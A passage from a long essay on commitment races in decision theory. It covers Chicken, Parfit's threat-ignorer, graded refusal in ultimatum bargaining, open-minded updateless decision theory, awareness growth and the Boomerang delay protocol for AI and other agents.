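In the Chicken model, hiding one's origins pushes e towards 1. Once e passes 9/11, Alice does better to withdraw the exception, as long as q is below 2/11. Disguised drivers then crash, and those who foresee this won't disguise themselves. But Alice also crashes into the drivers who really were committed already, so her expected payoff is 1 − 11q. The 2025 post granted that the commenter might be right, and suggested that even a simple agent might foresee a refusal if it followed from a simple enough rule. The post then expressed less confidence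 that commitment races end fairly.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a cruder policy in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguished threats from warnings. Someone who says he will do something unless he gets his way is giving a warning if doing it would hurt only the other person, and making a threat if it would hurt them both. A lender who says he will repossess a borrower's house is therefore giving a warning if repossession is in his own interest.

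Parfit imagined people who are transparent, so they can't deceive one another, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain a great deal by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that could destroy it. By regularly threatening to set it off, he forces the other to work for him.

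The victim can protect himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. The owner of the bomb has no reason to threaten him, because the victim is transparent and the owner can see that threats no longer work.

Ignoring threats deters people for the same reason that Alice's test of origin does, but a threat-ignorer considers only the payoffs, not how a commitment arose. A driver who committed to daring for reasons unrelated to Alice would still be making a threat by Parfit's definition, because a crash is worse for both of them, so a threat-ignorer would crash into him. In the model, ignoring threats is the policy of always daring, which is worth 1 − 11q.

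Parfit knew the policy was risky but thought the risk small, because threatening a known threat-ignorer would clearly be worse for the person making the threat. In his example of how the policy could go wrong, the owner of the bomb forgets for a moment that his victim has changed, and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The victim refuses, and they both die. Parfit concluded that becoming a threat-ignorer had been rational but refusing to hand over the coconut was not, since refusing was disastrous for the victim and better for no one. A defender of updatelessness would say that the refusal was rational too, because it belonged to the best policy, but would still have to count the forgetful bomb owner as part of q.

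Parfit also mentions that the bomb's owner foolishly didn't threaten to ignore such a change in his victim. If he had made that threat, becoming a threat-ignorer might have got them both killed at once. Becoming a threat-ignorer therefore works only if the victim can do it before the other side commits to punishing it.

### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and the risks of AI, proposed a more moderate response in a reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and he considers $5 each to be fair. The other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing unless he agrees. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done slightly better by asking for $5. In general, he would agree to a demand for d dollars, where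 d is more than 5, with a probability just below 5/d, which is about 55 per cent for a demand of $9.

This leaves Yudkowsky with about $3.33 on average when the other player demands $6, while a flat refusal would leave him with nothing. He doesn't need to know why or when the other player made the demand. Whether it comes from an honest disagreement about fairness or an attempt to exploit him, the other player wouldn't have gained anything by committing earlier.

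His refusals have to be final, however. If the other player can demand $9 and settle for $5 after a refusal, that player gains an average of 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about $7.22. The person who refused the first offer would therefore have to refuse the second as well, even though he would normally call it fair.

Alice can do something similar in Chicken. She can dare against drivers who haven't committed and swerve with a probability just below 9/11 against those who have. A responsive driver then expects slightly less than −1 from committing, so he swerves. In effect, this is a test of origin that passes people at random. Her payoff is about 1 − 3.6q, and she needs no evidence about anyone's motives.

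| Alice's policy | Average payoff | If q is 10% | If q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 1 − 11q | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| Make an exception for every committed driver | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Make the exception at random, just under 9 times in 11 | about 1 − 3.6q | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| Make the exception with a perfect test of origin | 1 − 2q | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Evidence about origin is still useful, because it lets Alice avoid more crashes with already-committed drivers while deterring the responsive ones just as well. (She could also discourage people from qualifying on purpose by charging them for using the exception.)

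### When both sides think they are being fair

Some years earlier, Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* had considered a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times, in which each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent might agree to cooperate in only three rounds, on condition that the first player cooperates in all four. The opponent would then get 14 and the first player 9. Yudkowsky thought a rational agent should refuse, because anyone who knew it would accept would offer it nothing else.

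But suppose the opponent sincerely believes that a fair result is 11 for the first player and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept a bargain one considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. So the first player can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. The opponent gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first player's view of fairness, so it has no incentive to fake a more self-serving view. Both still get more than the 8 they would each get without a deal.

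In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each player should get exactly what the other considers its fair share. That would give them 11 and 12, which is better for both. For the two bargainers with different solutions, it would give player 1 the 5 that player 2 thinks it deserves, and player 2 the 3.33 that player 1 thinks it deserves. They would waste 1.67 of the 10 available, but they wouldn't fight.

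The drawback is that player 1 loses nothing by exaggerating. It could claim that 9 was its fair share and would still get 5, while player 2's share would fall to 1. If player 1 sometimes met people who would concede 9, it would gain by exaggerating. Yudkowsky's rule penalizes each step away from the fair point to prevent this, although commenters noted that two players who trusted each other's decision procedures could make the penalty very small.

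The 2025 post on superintelligence adds a further penalty, which each player imposes for being punished itself. Suppose two players each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51, so both end up with 47 per cent. Each player therefore loses only a few points over a small disagreement, but a player who claims 70 per cent still takes a risk.

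Yudkowsky pointed out that the penalties must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make it worthwhile for everyone to become greedier. Suppose one person in five will agree to anything and everybody else uses the 5/6 rule. Demanding $6 of the $10 is then worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = $5.20 on average, which is more than the $5 from an even split. To remove the gain, the others would have to agree to $6 only 79 per cent of the time, and to $9 only 44 per cent of the time, so they would lose more deals because some people agree to anything.

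None of this determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of fairness, partly because there is no standard way to compare one agent's payoffs with another's, and hoped that working out how to use it might give clues to what it should be. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal treatment of his idea, likewise assumes that each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. If player 1 demands 6.67 and player 2 thinks 5 is fair, player 2 will agree just under three-quarters of the time. They will fight the rest of the time, which is far better than always fighting but still a heavy loss to suffer over an honest disagreement.

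### Whether the other side will adjust

Graded refusal deters demands only if the players making them adjust to it. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that they will. A player who commits to refusing unfair demands deliberately doesn't adjust to the other side, for fear of being exploited. The other side may reason the same way, commit to a high demand, and expect most players to give in.

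Martín Soto, another writer on decision theory, took this further in an exchange with Yudkowsky. One player could look at the other's notion of fairness and punish that player more the further the notion was from its own. An opponent who simply gave the best response to this policy would adopt the punisher's notion.

Suppose a player wants others to accept that $6 of the $10 is its fair share. It demands $6 from anyone who agrees with this, and they keep $4. It demands $8 from anyone who insists that $5 is fair and uses graded refusal. They agree just under five times in eight, so they keep about $1.25 on average. They would earn much more by accepting that $6 is fair. The punishment costs the player almost nothing, because graded refusal gives it slightly less than $5 whether it demands $6 or $8. Its victims could make the punishment expensive by refusing large demands more often, but they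 would then lose even more themselves.

Soto thought both arguments had some force and that it was unclear which was stronger. An agent should be stubborn if it expects others to adjust to it, and should adjust if it expects them to be stubborn. What it expects depends on its early beliefs, so this choice is another form of the trade-off between learning and bargaining strength.

Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would play a game in which whoever thinks one level further ahead gets $9. He expected them to use policies that gave an opponent no incentive to try to outsmart them. If he met someone who insisted on playing such a game, he would refuse to take less than $9, and no amount of extra sophistication on their part would change his answer. In his view, commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when an opponent seems committed.

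Soto accepted that a superintelligent agent could behave like this, and that most conceivably might. But he thought that "don't reward attempts to outsmart you" was a notion of fairness, and saw no reason to assume that most such agents would share it. An agent that began by believing that others were simulating it and adjusting to what they saw would have good reason to be stubborn. If that belief was wrong, both it and the agent that refused its demand would suffer.

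Yudkowsky also appealed to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In orthodox game theory, rational players must defect in a single game, but he had suspected that two highly intelligent players who knew enough about each other could do better. He recommended suspecting the same of agents in commitment races. DiGiovanni replies that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree on the improvement they want, whereas bargainers disagree about which improvement to choose, and greater ability doesn't obviously resolve that disagreement.

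The problem might go away if all capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way, but DiGiovanni doubts this will happen. Two agents could accept the same decision theory and still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence about each other. There is also no single most effective way to bargain, because what works depends on the opponent, and agents with different histories will have met different opponents. He still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, since more agents will accept them, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

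The critics seem to be right on the narrow point that graded refusal doesn't guarantee a fair result. It limits what an opponent can gain from an unfair demand, but not what its user loses to opponents who make such demands anyway. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't make such demands. That is a prediction about how those agents will think, and the Ultimatum example doesn't establish it.

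### A constraint against being exploited

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that an agent worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was less sure that the AI systems people actually build would. He suggested adding a constraint against being exploited to an agent that otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The agent would use a classifier to judge whether an imagined situation counts as exploitation, and would avoid any action that the classifier flagged strongly enough. Alternatively, it could treat being exploited as an extremely bad outcome in itself.

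Such a classifier could take account of how a threat arose, as Alice's test of origin does, without relying on a fixed definition. But like Alice, it might overlook a cleverly designed form of exploitation, or treat a reasonable request as bullying and start a needless fight.

An opponent that could simulate the agent in detail might search by brute force for a demand the classifier would let through. Kokotajlo thought an agent facing such an opponent was probably in serious trouble whatever it did. He also thought the classifier could count such a search as exploitation, which would leave the agent vulnerable only if it didn't know about the simulation. He suggested letting the agent revise its idea of exploitation through moral and philosophical reasoning, as judges reinterpret a constitution, while applying the current version to that reasoning so that nobody could use the reasoning as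 a back door.

As with graded refusal, the objection was that opponents might adopt their own constraints against compromising, for the same reasons. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits. Nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Opponents committed to harming anyone who resisted might still hurt such an agent badly. Whether the constraint is worth having therefore depends on how many such opponents there are, just as the value of always daring depends on q.

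He was fairly optimistic about that number, because bullying is unattractive when people generally expect resistance. In Chicken, suppose a share d of drivers swerve for anyone who swerves but dare against anyone committed to daring, and the rest always swerve. Against this population, committing to dare is worth 1 − 11d and swerving is worth 0, so committing is worse than swerving if more than one driver in eleven resists.

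Kokotajlo added that real agents rarely start out as the bullies and cowards of his original argument. People have inherited defences such as anger and a sense of fairness, and machines may pick up similar habits from people. But a driver who committed when he thought hardly anyone would resist can't back out when he learns that one in five will. If he meets a driver who resists, both will get −10.

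## Exceptions that need not be listed in advance

So far, Alice and player 1 have made exceptions only for kinds of opponent they already had in mind. The reader who recommended conditional commitments to Kokotajlo argued that an agent can also make an exception for a commitment X it has never thought of, as long as the agents who care about X can predict how it will react when it learns of X.

Nobody can plan for a specific new idea, because considering the idea already means having it. But as Pettigrew points out, someone can easily be disposed to respond in a certain way to something they have never imagined. For example, a customs officer whose rule is to hold any fruit that isn't on a list will hold an unlisted durian, even if the officer has never heard of one. An importer who knows about durians can predict this.

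A predictable reaction isn't enough, though. Player 1 already reacted predictably to believers in the Nash solution, by treating them as bullies and fighting. Any policy that covers every situation prescribes some response to X, but that response may be terrible. Player 1 needed a general rule that would work well in cases it had never imagined and that opponents couldn't exploit. "Accept whatever a sincere counterpart considers fair" would have prevented the fight with player 2, but it would also have required player 1 to accept a share of 1 if the next counterpart sincerely considered that fair.

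### Agreeing on a model and listening to reasons

In a reply to Kokotajlo, Jesse Clifton suggested separating two problems that early commitment combines. The first is equilibrium selection, here the choice of a bargaining solution. The second is that the agent commits before it has thought enough about the world. To address the second, he proposed a protocol in which bargainers first agree on a model of the world and then apply a bargaining solution to it.

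Suppose two players have 10 to divide and both accept the Nash solution. If neither can get anything without a deal, each gets 5. If player 2 could get 2 elsewhere, the solution maximises u1 × (u2 − 2), which gives player 1 4 and player 2 6. If player 1 had committed years earlier to insisting on 5, the two would now be in conflict. If it had committed to the protocol instead, it would accept 4 once both had established that the alternative was real, even if it had never imagined an alternative of that kind. But this gives player 2 a reason to fake an alternative, so the protocol must include standards of evidence, and reasonable agents could choose different standards.

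Clifton saw that the original difficulty might return, because a counterpart might have committed to a protocol that the agent had never thought of but would have found acceptable. He tentatively suggested giving the agent a trusted "deliberation module" that would produce and examine arguments without a fixed agenda. The agent would commit to its own protocol unless the counterpart's reasons convinced the module otherwise.

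Kokotajlo thought the protocol might be a reasonable commitment but had many questions about the details. It would have to be flexible enough for agents with somewhat different protocols, and he wondered what would happen with an agent that was otherwise cooperative but didn't want to agree on a model. He also wanted a stronger reason to think this commitment was safe, because several that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous. Clifton agreed that this worry was warranted. He thought someone should at least formalise such commitments and find out whether they guaranteed anything, leaving aside the choice of a solution.

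Kokotajlo liked the deliberation module, provided that it was neither a coward nor a bully. He wanted it to reason about Schelling points and universal principles, not about which action has the best expected outcome given its current beliefs. Suppose player 2 announces that it has bound itself to fight unless player 1 accepts 3. A module that weighs consequences has a good reason to accept, since 3 is better than 0. A module that reasons from principles can check whether the argument for accepting would still have force if player 2 had not bound itself. The threat would fail this test, though an argument for the Nash solution might pass it.

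The module can apply this test to arguments nobody has made yet, so the test is a candidate for a general rule. But player 1 will still fight a counterpart that can't back down and whose principles the module rejects.

Another reader wanted to allow for honest oversights. The agent would punish whatever its best current definition counted as bullying. If it then found that it had punished someone for following a standard it hadn't thought of, it would compensate them and make some sacrifice to prove that it wasn't merely giving in. The reader realised that this might fail against an opponent who simulated only the first hundred steps of the agent's thinking, since that opponent would never find out that the agent makes amends. Kokotajlo thought the idea was pretty good and similar to ones he favoured, but he suspected that it had undiscovered flaws.

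### A catch-all for the unforeseen

Alice could more simply include a catch-all hypothesis that all the specific possibilities she has thought of are wrong. One critic of elaborate schemes for handling unawareness argued that this is all she needs. If she knows her model is imperfect, she can be somewhat conservative, which just means using different probabilities.

In the version of Chicken that Macé and colleagues use, Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she gives way and −10 if they crash. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something she hasn't thought of is true, and guesses that always daring would then get her −10. Always daring gets her −2 on average, so she does better to give way to anyone who dares, which gets her −1. If she guesses −3 instead, always daring gets her −0.6 on average, and she should commit to it. The catch-all can make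 her more careful, but how careful depends on her guess about a situation she can't describe.

Suppose she commits to daring and then sees the other driver dare, which none of her specific hypotheses allowed for. Two explanations occur to her. He may dare no matter what, or he may have swerved and her senses have deceived her. She should swerve in the first case and keep going in the second, but the catch-all lumped the two together. She also has to divide the 20 per cent between them, and the catch-all does not specify how. If she gives half to the driver who always dares, that is 10 per cent, the probability at which always daring and giving way are equally good with these payoffs.

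Clifton agreed that Alice should include a catch-all and that it could prevent some bad commitments. But once she thinks of a specific possibility, she still has to decide whether to keep judging her commitment by the beliefs she had before.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if it ignores new possibilities and sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent instead revises its prior, the probabilities it uses to judge policies. It asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the policy that would have been best given that prior.

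Their example is again Alice's game against a predictor who may be normal or may be crazy, meaning he dares no matter what. A crazy predictor need not be irrational. He might enjoy crashes, or be committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across. At first, Alice has thought only of the normal type.

Macé and colleagues assume that if Alice sees the predictor dare, she will think of the crazy type. Her policy therefore has to cover three situations: she sees a swerve, she sees a dare while still unaware of the crazy type, or she sees a dare and is aware of it. The second never arises in this game, but it is part of the game as Alice first understands it. The normal predictor foresees what she will do in all three, even though she hasn't yet thought of the crazy type. If she would dare even after thinking of it, he swerves, and the idea never occurs to her. If she would swerve,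 he dares, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve.

When Alice thinks of the crazy type, she works out the probability p she should have given it at the start. Always daring is worth −10p and giving way is worth −1, so she should give way only if p is above one in ten. Macé and colleagues mention two ways she might estimate p. She could treat the two types as equally likely, which would make p one half and lead her to give way. More realistically, she could consider which evolutionary processes shape other drivers and how often those processes produce one who never swerves.

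This differs from ordinary updating on evidence. Under the standard rule, an agent that was certain its list of possibilities was complete can never give a new one any probability. Suppose Alice adds the crazy type to her list anyway, with a probability of 5 per cent, and then updates in the ordinary way. A normal predictor would have swerved if she was committed to daring, so when this one dares, she concludes that it is crazy and swerves. An open-minded Alice draws the same conclusion about the predictor but doesn't act on it. She follows the policy that was best when crazy predictors had a 5 per cent chance, which is to dare, and so she crashes.

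The table compares four versions of Alice, assuming that the open-minded ones arrive at the true share of crazy predictors.

| How Alice treats the new possibility | If 5% are crazy | If 30% are crazy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (closed-minded) | −0.5 | −3 |
| Updates and gives the best response | −1 | −1 |
| Revises her prior (open-minded) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Revises it unless others could exploit this | −0.5 | −3 |

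The same reasoning applies to player 1, which had never heard of the Nash solution. Suppose a share p of its counterparts are already committed to the Nash solution and will fight, while the rest are responsive and will concede 6.67 if player 1 always insists on it. Insisting is then worth 6.67 × (1 − p). If player 1 instead accepts 5 from anyone committed to the Nash solution, the responsive agents will all commit to it too, and player 1 will get 5 every time. When an open-minded player 1 first hears of the Nash solution, it should settle for 5 only if it concludes that it should have expected more than a quarter of its counterparts to be committed to it already. It can reach this conclusion without having listed the exception in advance.

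An open-minded agent still chooses only among policies that are consistent with what it has already done, so if Alice has thrown out her steering wheel, a better prior won't help her. The proposal applies to commitments that an agent keeps through its reasoning.

An agent can't always be closed-minded either. It may discover a rule that makes its planned action impossible, and then its old plan gives it no guidance. Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could then become open-minded, or follow the possible policy closest to its original plan.

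### Acting strangely on purpose

If 30 per cent of predictors are crazy, Alice does worse against the normal ones by being open-minded. They would swerve for a closed-minded Alice, giving her 0. If she is open-minded, they dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain by making it aware of something, and the policy it then prefers does worse against that adversary than its old one.

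Macé and colleagues considered a variant of Alice who revises her prior except when doing so would make her exploitable. In this game, she always dares. She gets 0 instead of −1 from the normal predictors but loses 10 instead of 1 to the crazy ones. With 30 per cent of them crazy, she averages −3, whereas giving way would get her −1. No version of Alice can both be unexploitable and choose the best policy by her revised prior in every such game. They prefer the version that chooses the best policy, because they think the other attaches too much importance to not being exploited. Anyone who accepts the revised probabilities has to agree that giving way is the better policy here.

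Kokotajlo objected that this was the commitment race again. Agents would commit to "crazy" strategies because they expected others to notice, and expected those others to revise their priors to include such strategies and conclude that they should have been committed to giving way all along. He accepted that an agent's revised prior might be harder to influence than its ordinary beliefs, since behaviour the agent had already considered possible wouldn't change the prior. But he doubted that this would solve the whole problem.

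Clifton and his co-authors replied that they had already discussed this kind of exploitation and didn't see why it was objectionable. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and thought them common enough, she would have chosen to give way, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Kokotajlo asked how this differed from ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats could also say they would have wanted to give in if they had known from the beginning that the threat was coming. The reply was that Alice imagines having known only that such a threat was possible, and she gives way only if the threat was likely enough to justify it.

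Kokotajlo and his critics seem to be answering different questions, and both are right. The race continues, and an open-minded agent is no worse off than one that was aware of everything from the start. These claims are compatible because even a fully aware agent can be in a bad position if enough of its opponents have already committed.

How much an opponent can gain by acting strangely depends on how Alice sets her prior. If she gives every type the same probability, a single strange act raises the probability of the crazy type from zero to one half, and any opponent who does something new will win. If she instead thinks about what produces such drivers and arrives at 5 per cent, a normal predictor who dares will crash.

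The right value of p may depend on what other drivers expect. Macé and colleagues count a predictor as crazy if he dares because he wrongly predicts that Alice will swerve. Suppose 5 per cent of drivers would dare no matter what, and another 8 per cent dare because they have heard that open-minded agents are easy to frighten. Together they make up 13 per cent, which is above the threshold, so Alice should give way, and if she does, the 8 per cent were right about her.

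Kokotajlo had also asked what the proposal achieves if it doesn't stop the race. The reply was that it removes a reason to avoid thinking. Agents in a race commit based on crude priors because they fear that thinking longer will weaken their position. An open-minded agent can keep discovering possibilities, because it will use them only to choose the policy it should have chosen at the start. On this view, other agents gain an incentive to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know.

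That last claim is too strong, because an opponent can choose which possibilities to mention. Suppose 13 per cent of drivers appear never to swerve, but 8 of those 13 are bluffing and will swerve at the last moment if Alice doesn't. Alice dares if she knows about neither group, and also if she knows about both, since the real danger is only 5 per cent. But if an opponent tells her about the drivers who never swerve and not about the bluffers, she gives way, which is a worse choice than she would have made knowing about neither.

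Open-minded agents might also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: revising the prior takes more computation, the agent might fear ending up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, and other agents might respond better to a closed-minded agent. A closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. That is a strong temptation in a commitment race, but an agent that yields to it will be stuck with whatever it had thought of by then.

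### Letting in evidence as well

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argued that agents following updateless decision theory (UDT) need to be open to more than new possibilities. He imagined a Counterfactual Mugging in which the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have handed over the money. By the usual argument, the agent should pay every week forever. Demski suspected that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish. Some readers did not share this reaction and saw the payments as instalments on a single bet. He later accepted that the example persuades mainly those who already agree with him.

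His other example is more convincing. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 1 per cent to a Lizard World, whose inhabitants give a reward worth $100,000 to anyone with a policy of updating on evidence in the ordinary way. In a single Counterfactual Mugging with a prize of $1,000, paying has an expected value of $450, or about $446 after allowing for the 1 per cent chance of Lizard World. Refusing has an expected value of $1,000, because of the 1 per cent chance of the lizards' reward. The agent will therefore refuse even when it can plainly see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards.

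An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and such a prior will contain a lot of nonsense like this. An agent that updates in the ordinary way soon stops caring about the lizards, but an updateless one never does. A commenter pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, though he still thought it unlikely that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out.

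A conditional policy can easily include the exception "unless the evidence points the other way", but this doesn't solve the problem, because a system's prior may lead it to leave the exception out. In an example from the discussion of Demski's essay, an AI system thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be the right thing to make. Making the right thing is worth 90 if it is puppies and 100 if it is rainbows, and making the wrong thing is worth 0. Following the evidence is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so an updateless system has no trouble learning. But suppose the right thing is worth just as much when made in the situation that didn't come about. Always making rainbows then has a half chance of being worth 200, or 100 on average, while following the evidence is still worth 95. The system therefore makes rainbows even when the evidence points to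 puppies.

Demski described one possible remedy, a condition he called Eventual Learning. The agent judges its policy using beliefs that include everything it had observed up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. With a lag of one year, the agent would pay the weekly $100 for a year after the toss, about $5,200 in all, and then stop. Demski didn't claim that rationality requires this. Its weakness in a bargaining dispute is that an opponent who knows the lag can wait for it to run out.

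It also goes further than the original proposal. The agent that Macé and colleagues described revises its prior when it thinks of new possibilities or of better principles for setting priors, but not because of observations alone. Lizard World would still be a problem for that agent, because it has already thought of the lizards and simply gives them too much weight.

Demski imagined a critic telling him that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is its best description of reality. He answered that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be, just as Alice might trust Bob's judgment because he has seen more than she has. An agent that expects this has a reason to leave its later self some freedom. One commenter replied that no general method can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, because somebody might punish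 the agent for updating on anything. Demski was willing to assume that no such punishment happens in order to get clean results. He also thought that an agent could accept such bets some of the time and so get part of both benefits. The commenter didn't dispute that, but pointed out that the agent must still give up one or the other in each case.

Demski's sequel, *Geometric UDT* (2025), offers the concrete proposal that he said his earlier essay lacked. The agent treats the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation. Each hypothesis's fallback is what the agent would get by updating in the ordinary way if that hypothesis were true. The agent then picks the policy with the largest product of gains over these fallbacks, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

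Suppose the hypotheses are heads and tails. In a single Counterfactual Mugging, again with a prize of $1,000, paying costs the heads side $100 and the tails side can offer nothing in return, so there is no deal. If there is a second mugging with the sides of the coin reversed, a policy of paying in both leaves each side $900 better off, and the agent will pay. This method also limits the effect of extravagant promises. If the lizards multiply their reward by a thousand, every product rises by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the fallback is to update in the ordinary way, which already suits the lizards. If no hypothesis may end up below its fallback, they can veto every payment.

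### Whether the revised prior is well defined

When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to work out what prior probability it should have given that possibility. Macé and colleagues don't explain how. They assume the agent has some theory for setting priors, which may improve as the agent reflects, and they admit it isn't clear whether good principles for this exist.

Pettigrew gives a reason to doubt that rationality alone can supply the answer. He took six arguments for the standard rule for learning from evidence and tried to extend each to awareness growth. The extended arguments reach different conclusions. Two place no constraint on the new beliefs. Two constrain the agent's overall plan for revising its beliefs, but so loosely that almost any particular revision could be part of an acceptable plan. The last two require the agent to keep its old probabilities when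 it merely divides an old possibility more finely, which Pettigrew considers too strict. Even those two require nothing when the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as the crazy predictor does.

Under a popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism, the agent preserves the ratios between its old probabilities. Pettigrew rejects it, partly because of an example from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so the probability that it is a tenant is one half. Then you realize there may be a second tenant. If you preserve the ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, which leaves no probability for the second tenant.

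Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't help Alice even if it were right. She started with only one type of predictor, so she has no ratios to preserve, and p could be anything. If she treats all types as equally likely, p depends on how she divides predictors into types. With one normal type and one crazy type, p is one half and she gives way. If she had happened to divide normal predictors into ten types, p would be one in eleven and she would dare.

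Mathematical claims make this worse. Kokotajlo suspected that revising the prior helps at best with what agents learn by observation, and that the race returns for what they learn by reasoning. Clifton and his co-authors described a case in which an agent first thinks of a claim at the same moment it sees a proof. An open-minded agent is then supposed to work out how likely it should have thought the claim was before seeing the proof, and nobody has a satisfactory way to do that. Clifton and his co-authors accepted this as a problem but said that it affects every decision theory that relies on such probabilities.

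Pettigrew's account of what happens to old beliefs is close to the test that an open-minded agent applies. He thinks old beliefs tend to lose their authority when someone realises that they would have started with different ones if they had been aware of the new possibility. The effect is usually local. If you learn of a political position you had never heard of, you may rethink a friend's politics, but you won't rethink the number of white rhinos. But Pettigrew is describing what people do, and he holds that no norm determines when old beliefs should keep their authority. Two people could therefore become aware of the same possibility and respond differently without either being irrational.

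Some philosophers believe that a body of evidence permits only one rational set of beliefs. If they are right, the revised prior is well defined, and anyone who knew the correct theory could calculate it. If Pettigrew is right, an opponent needs to know more about an agent than that it is rational and open-minded. When player 1 first hears of the Nash solution, it might decide that it should have expected one in ten counterparts to be committed to that solution, and so fight. It might equally decide on three in ten, and settle for 5. Player 2 can't tell which player 1 will do unless it knows how player 1 sets its priors, and player 1 may not have worked that out yet.

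## Clauses for when commitments still clash

Player 1 couldn't make an exception for believers in the Nash solution because it had never heard of them. But it could have foreseen that somebody's demand might be incompatible with its own. A commitment can include a clause for that case: "I will insist on 6.67, but if our demands turn out to be incompatible, I will do this instead of fighting." To add such a clause, an agent has to foresee that demands may clash, but it doesn't need to foresee which demand will clash with its own.

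It still has to decide what to do instead of fighting. The simplest answer is to give way. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* considers two AI systems that could each demand 60 per cent of a resource unless they verify that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Each may leave out this exception because it expects the other to exploit it by demanding a lot. Alice faced the same problem when she considered swerving for committed drivers. A better clause would either set a rule for who gives way or make the fight less destructive without requiring anyone to give way.

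### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol keeps every commitment provisional for a fixed period, such as a minute, after an agent publishes it. In Chicken, this is like a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window and having it come back a minute later, when the driver can either catch it or let it go for good.

Suppose Alice commits to daring, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Within their own one-minute limit, each submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw the commitment. They open the decisions only after the deadline. Only Bob may make his decision depend on the other's, because he committed second.

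Bob can confirm regardless of what Alice does, or confirm only if she withdraws. He gets 1 either way if she withdraws, but if she confirms, the first choice gets him −10 and the second −1. The conditional choice is never worse, and confirming regardless can't pressure her into withdrawing because she can't see his decision. If Alice expects him to reason like this, she will confirm and get 1.

The delay also helps with unforeseen disputes. If player 2 publishes its demand for 5 shortly after player 1 publishes its demand for 6.67, player 2 can discover the clash during the delay, withdraw, and take 3.33. Neither player needs to have heard of the other's bargaining solution beforehand.

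Alice and Bob can also improve on a hasty result. In one example, Bob would lose 20 by swerving into a hedge, while Alice would gain 10. He offers a new commitment under which both stop, and he publicly admits that she is the braver driver and pays her 1. He would lose only 1, and she would gain 11. Alice needs to know that he will keep his word, so under a further rule he can allow her earlier decision to depend on his later one. She may turn the offer down and wait for a better one, but if she waits too long, there may be no time left for another offer.

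Once the commitments are public, neither agent gains by thinking or acting faster. Agents still race to publish first, because the first to publish usually wins. This race is less dangerous than an ordinary commitment race, because an agent can still withdraw a foolish demand after publishing it.

Several of the rules exist to prevent new races. If agents could shorten the delay or reveal their decisions early, they would race to do so. To deter early reveals, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. Submitting a sealed decision very quickly would also hint at stubbornness, so the protocol may need an earliest time for submissions. An agent might still get around the rules by announcing its decision and paying a reliable go-between to seal and submit it. It might also crash on purpose occasionally to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

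A more basic limitation is that others can still predict a sealed decision. If Alice can foresee that Bob will confirm regardless of what she does, she will withdraw, and Bob again benefits from being stubborn. The protocol therefore suits agents that learn of commitments by observing them, but not agents that predict them, because among predictors, who commits "first" doesn't depend on the order in time.

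It also needs someone to enforce it. Everyone has to accept a single record of when each commitment was published, which might be kept on a blockchain or by an international body. Commitments made elsewhere must be less credible or more burdensome, because otherwise Alice could bind herself at once by other means. Participants could penalise outside commitments, but each would prefer to leave this to the others. They would probably find the system easiest to set up before they knew which of them would be fastest.

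### A less destructive clash

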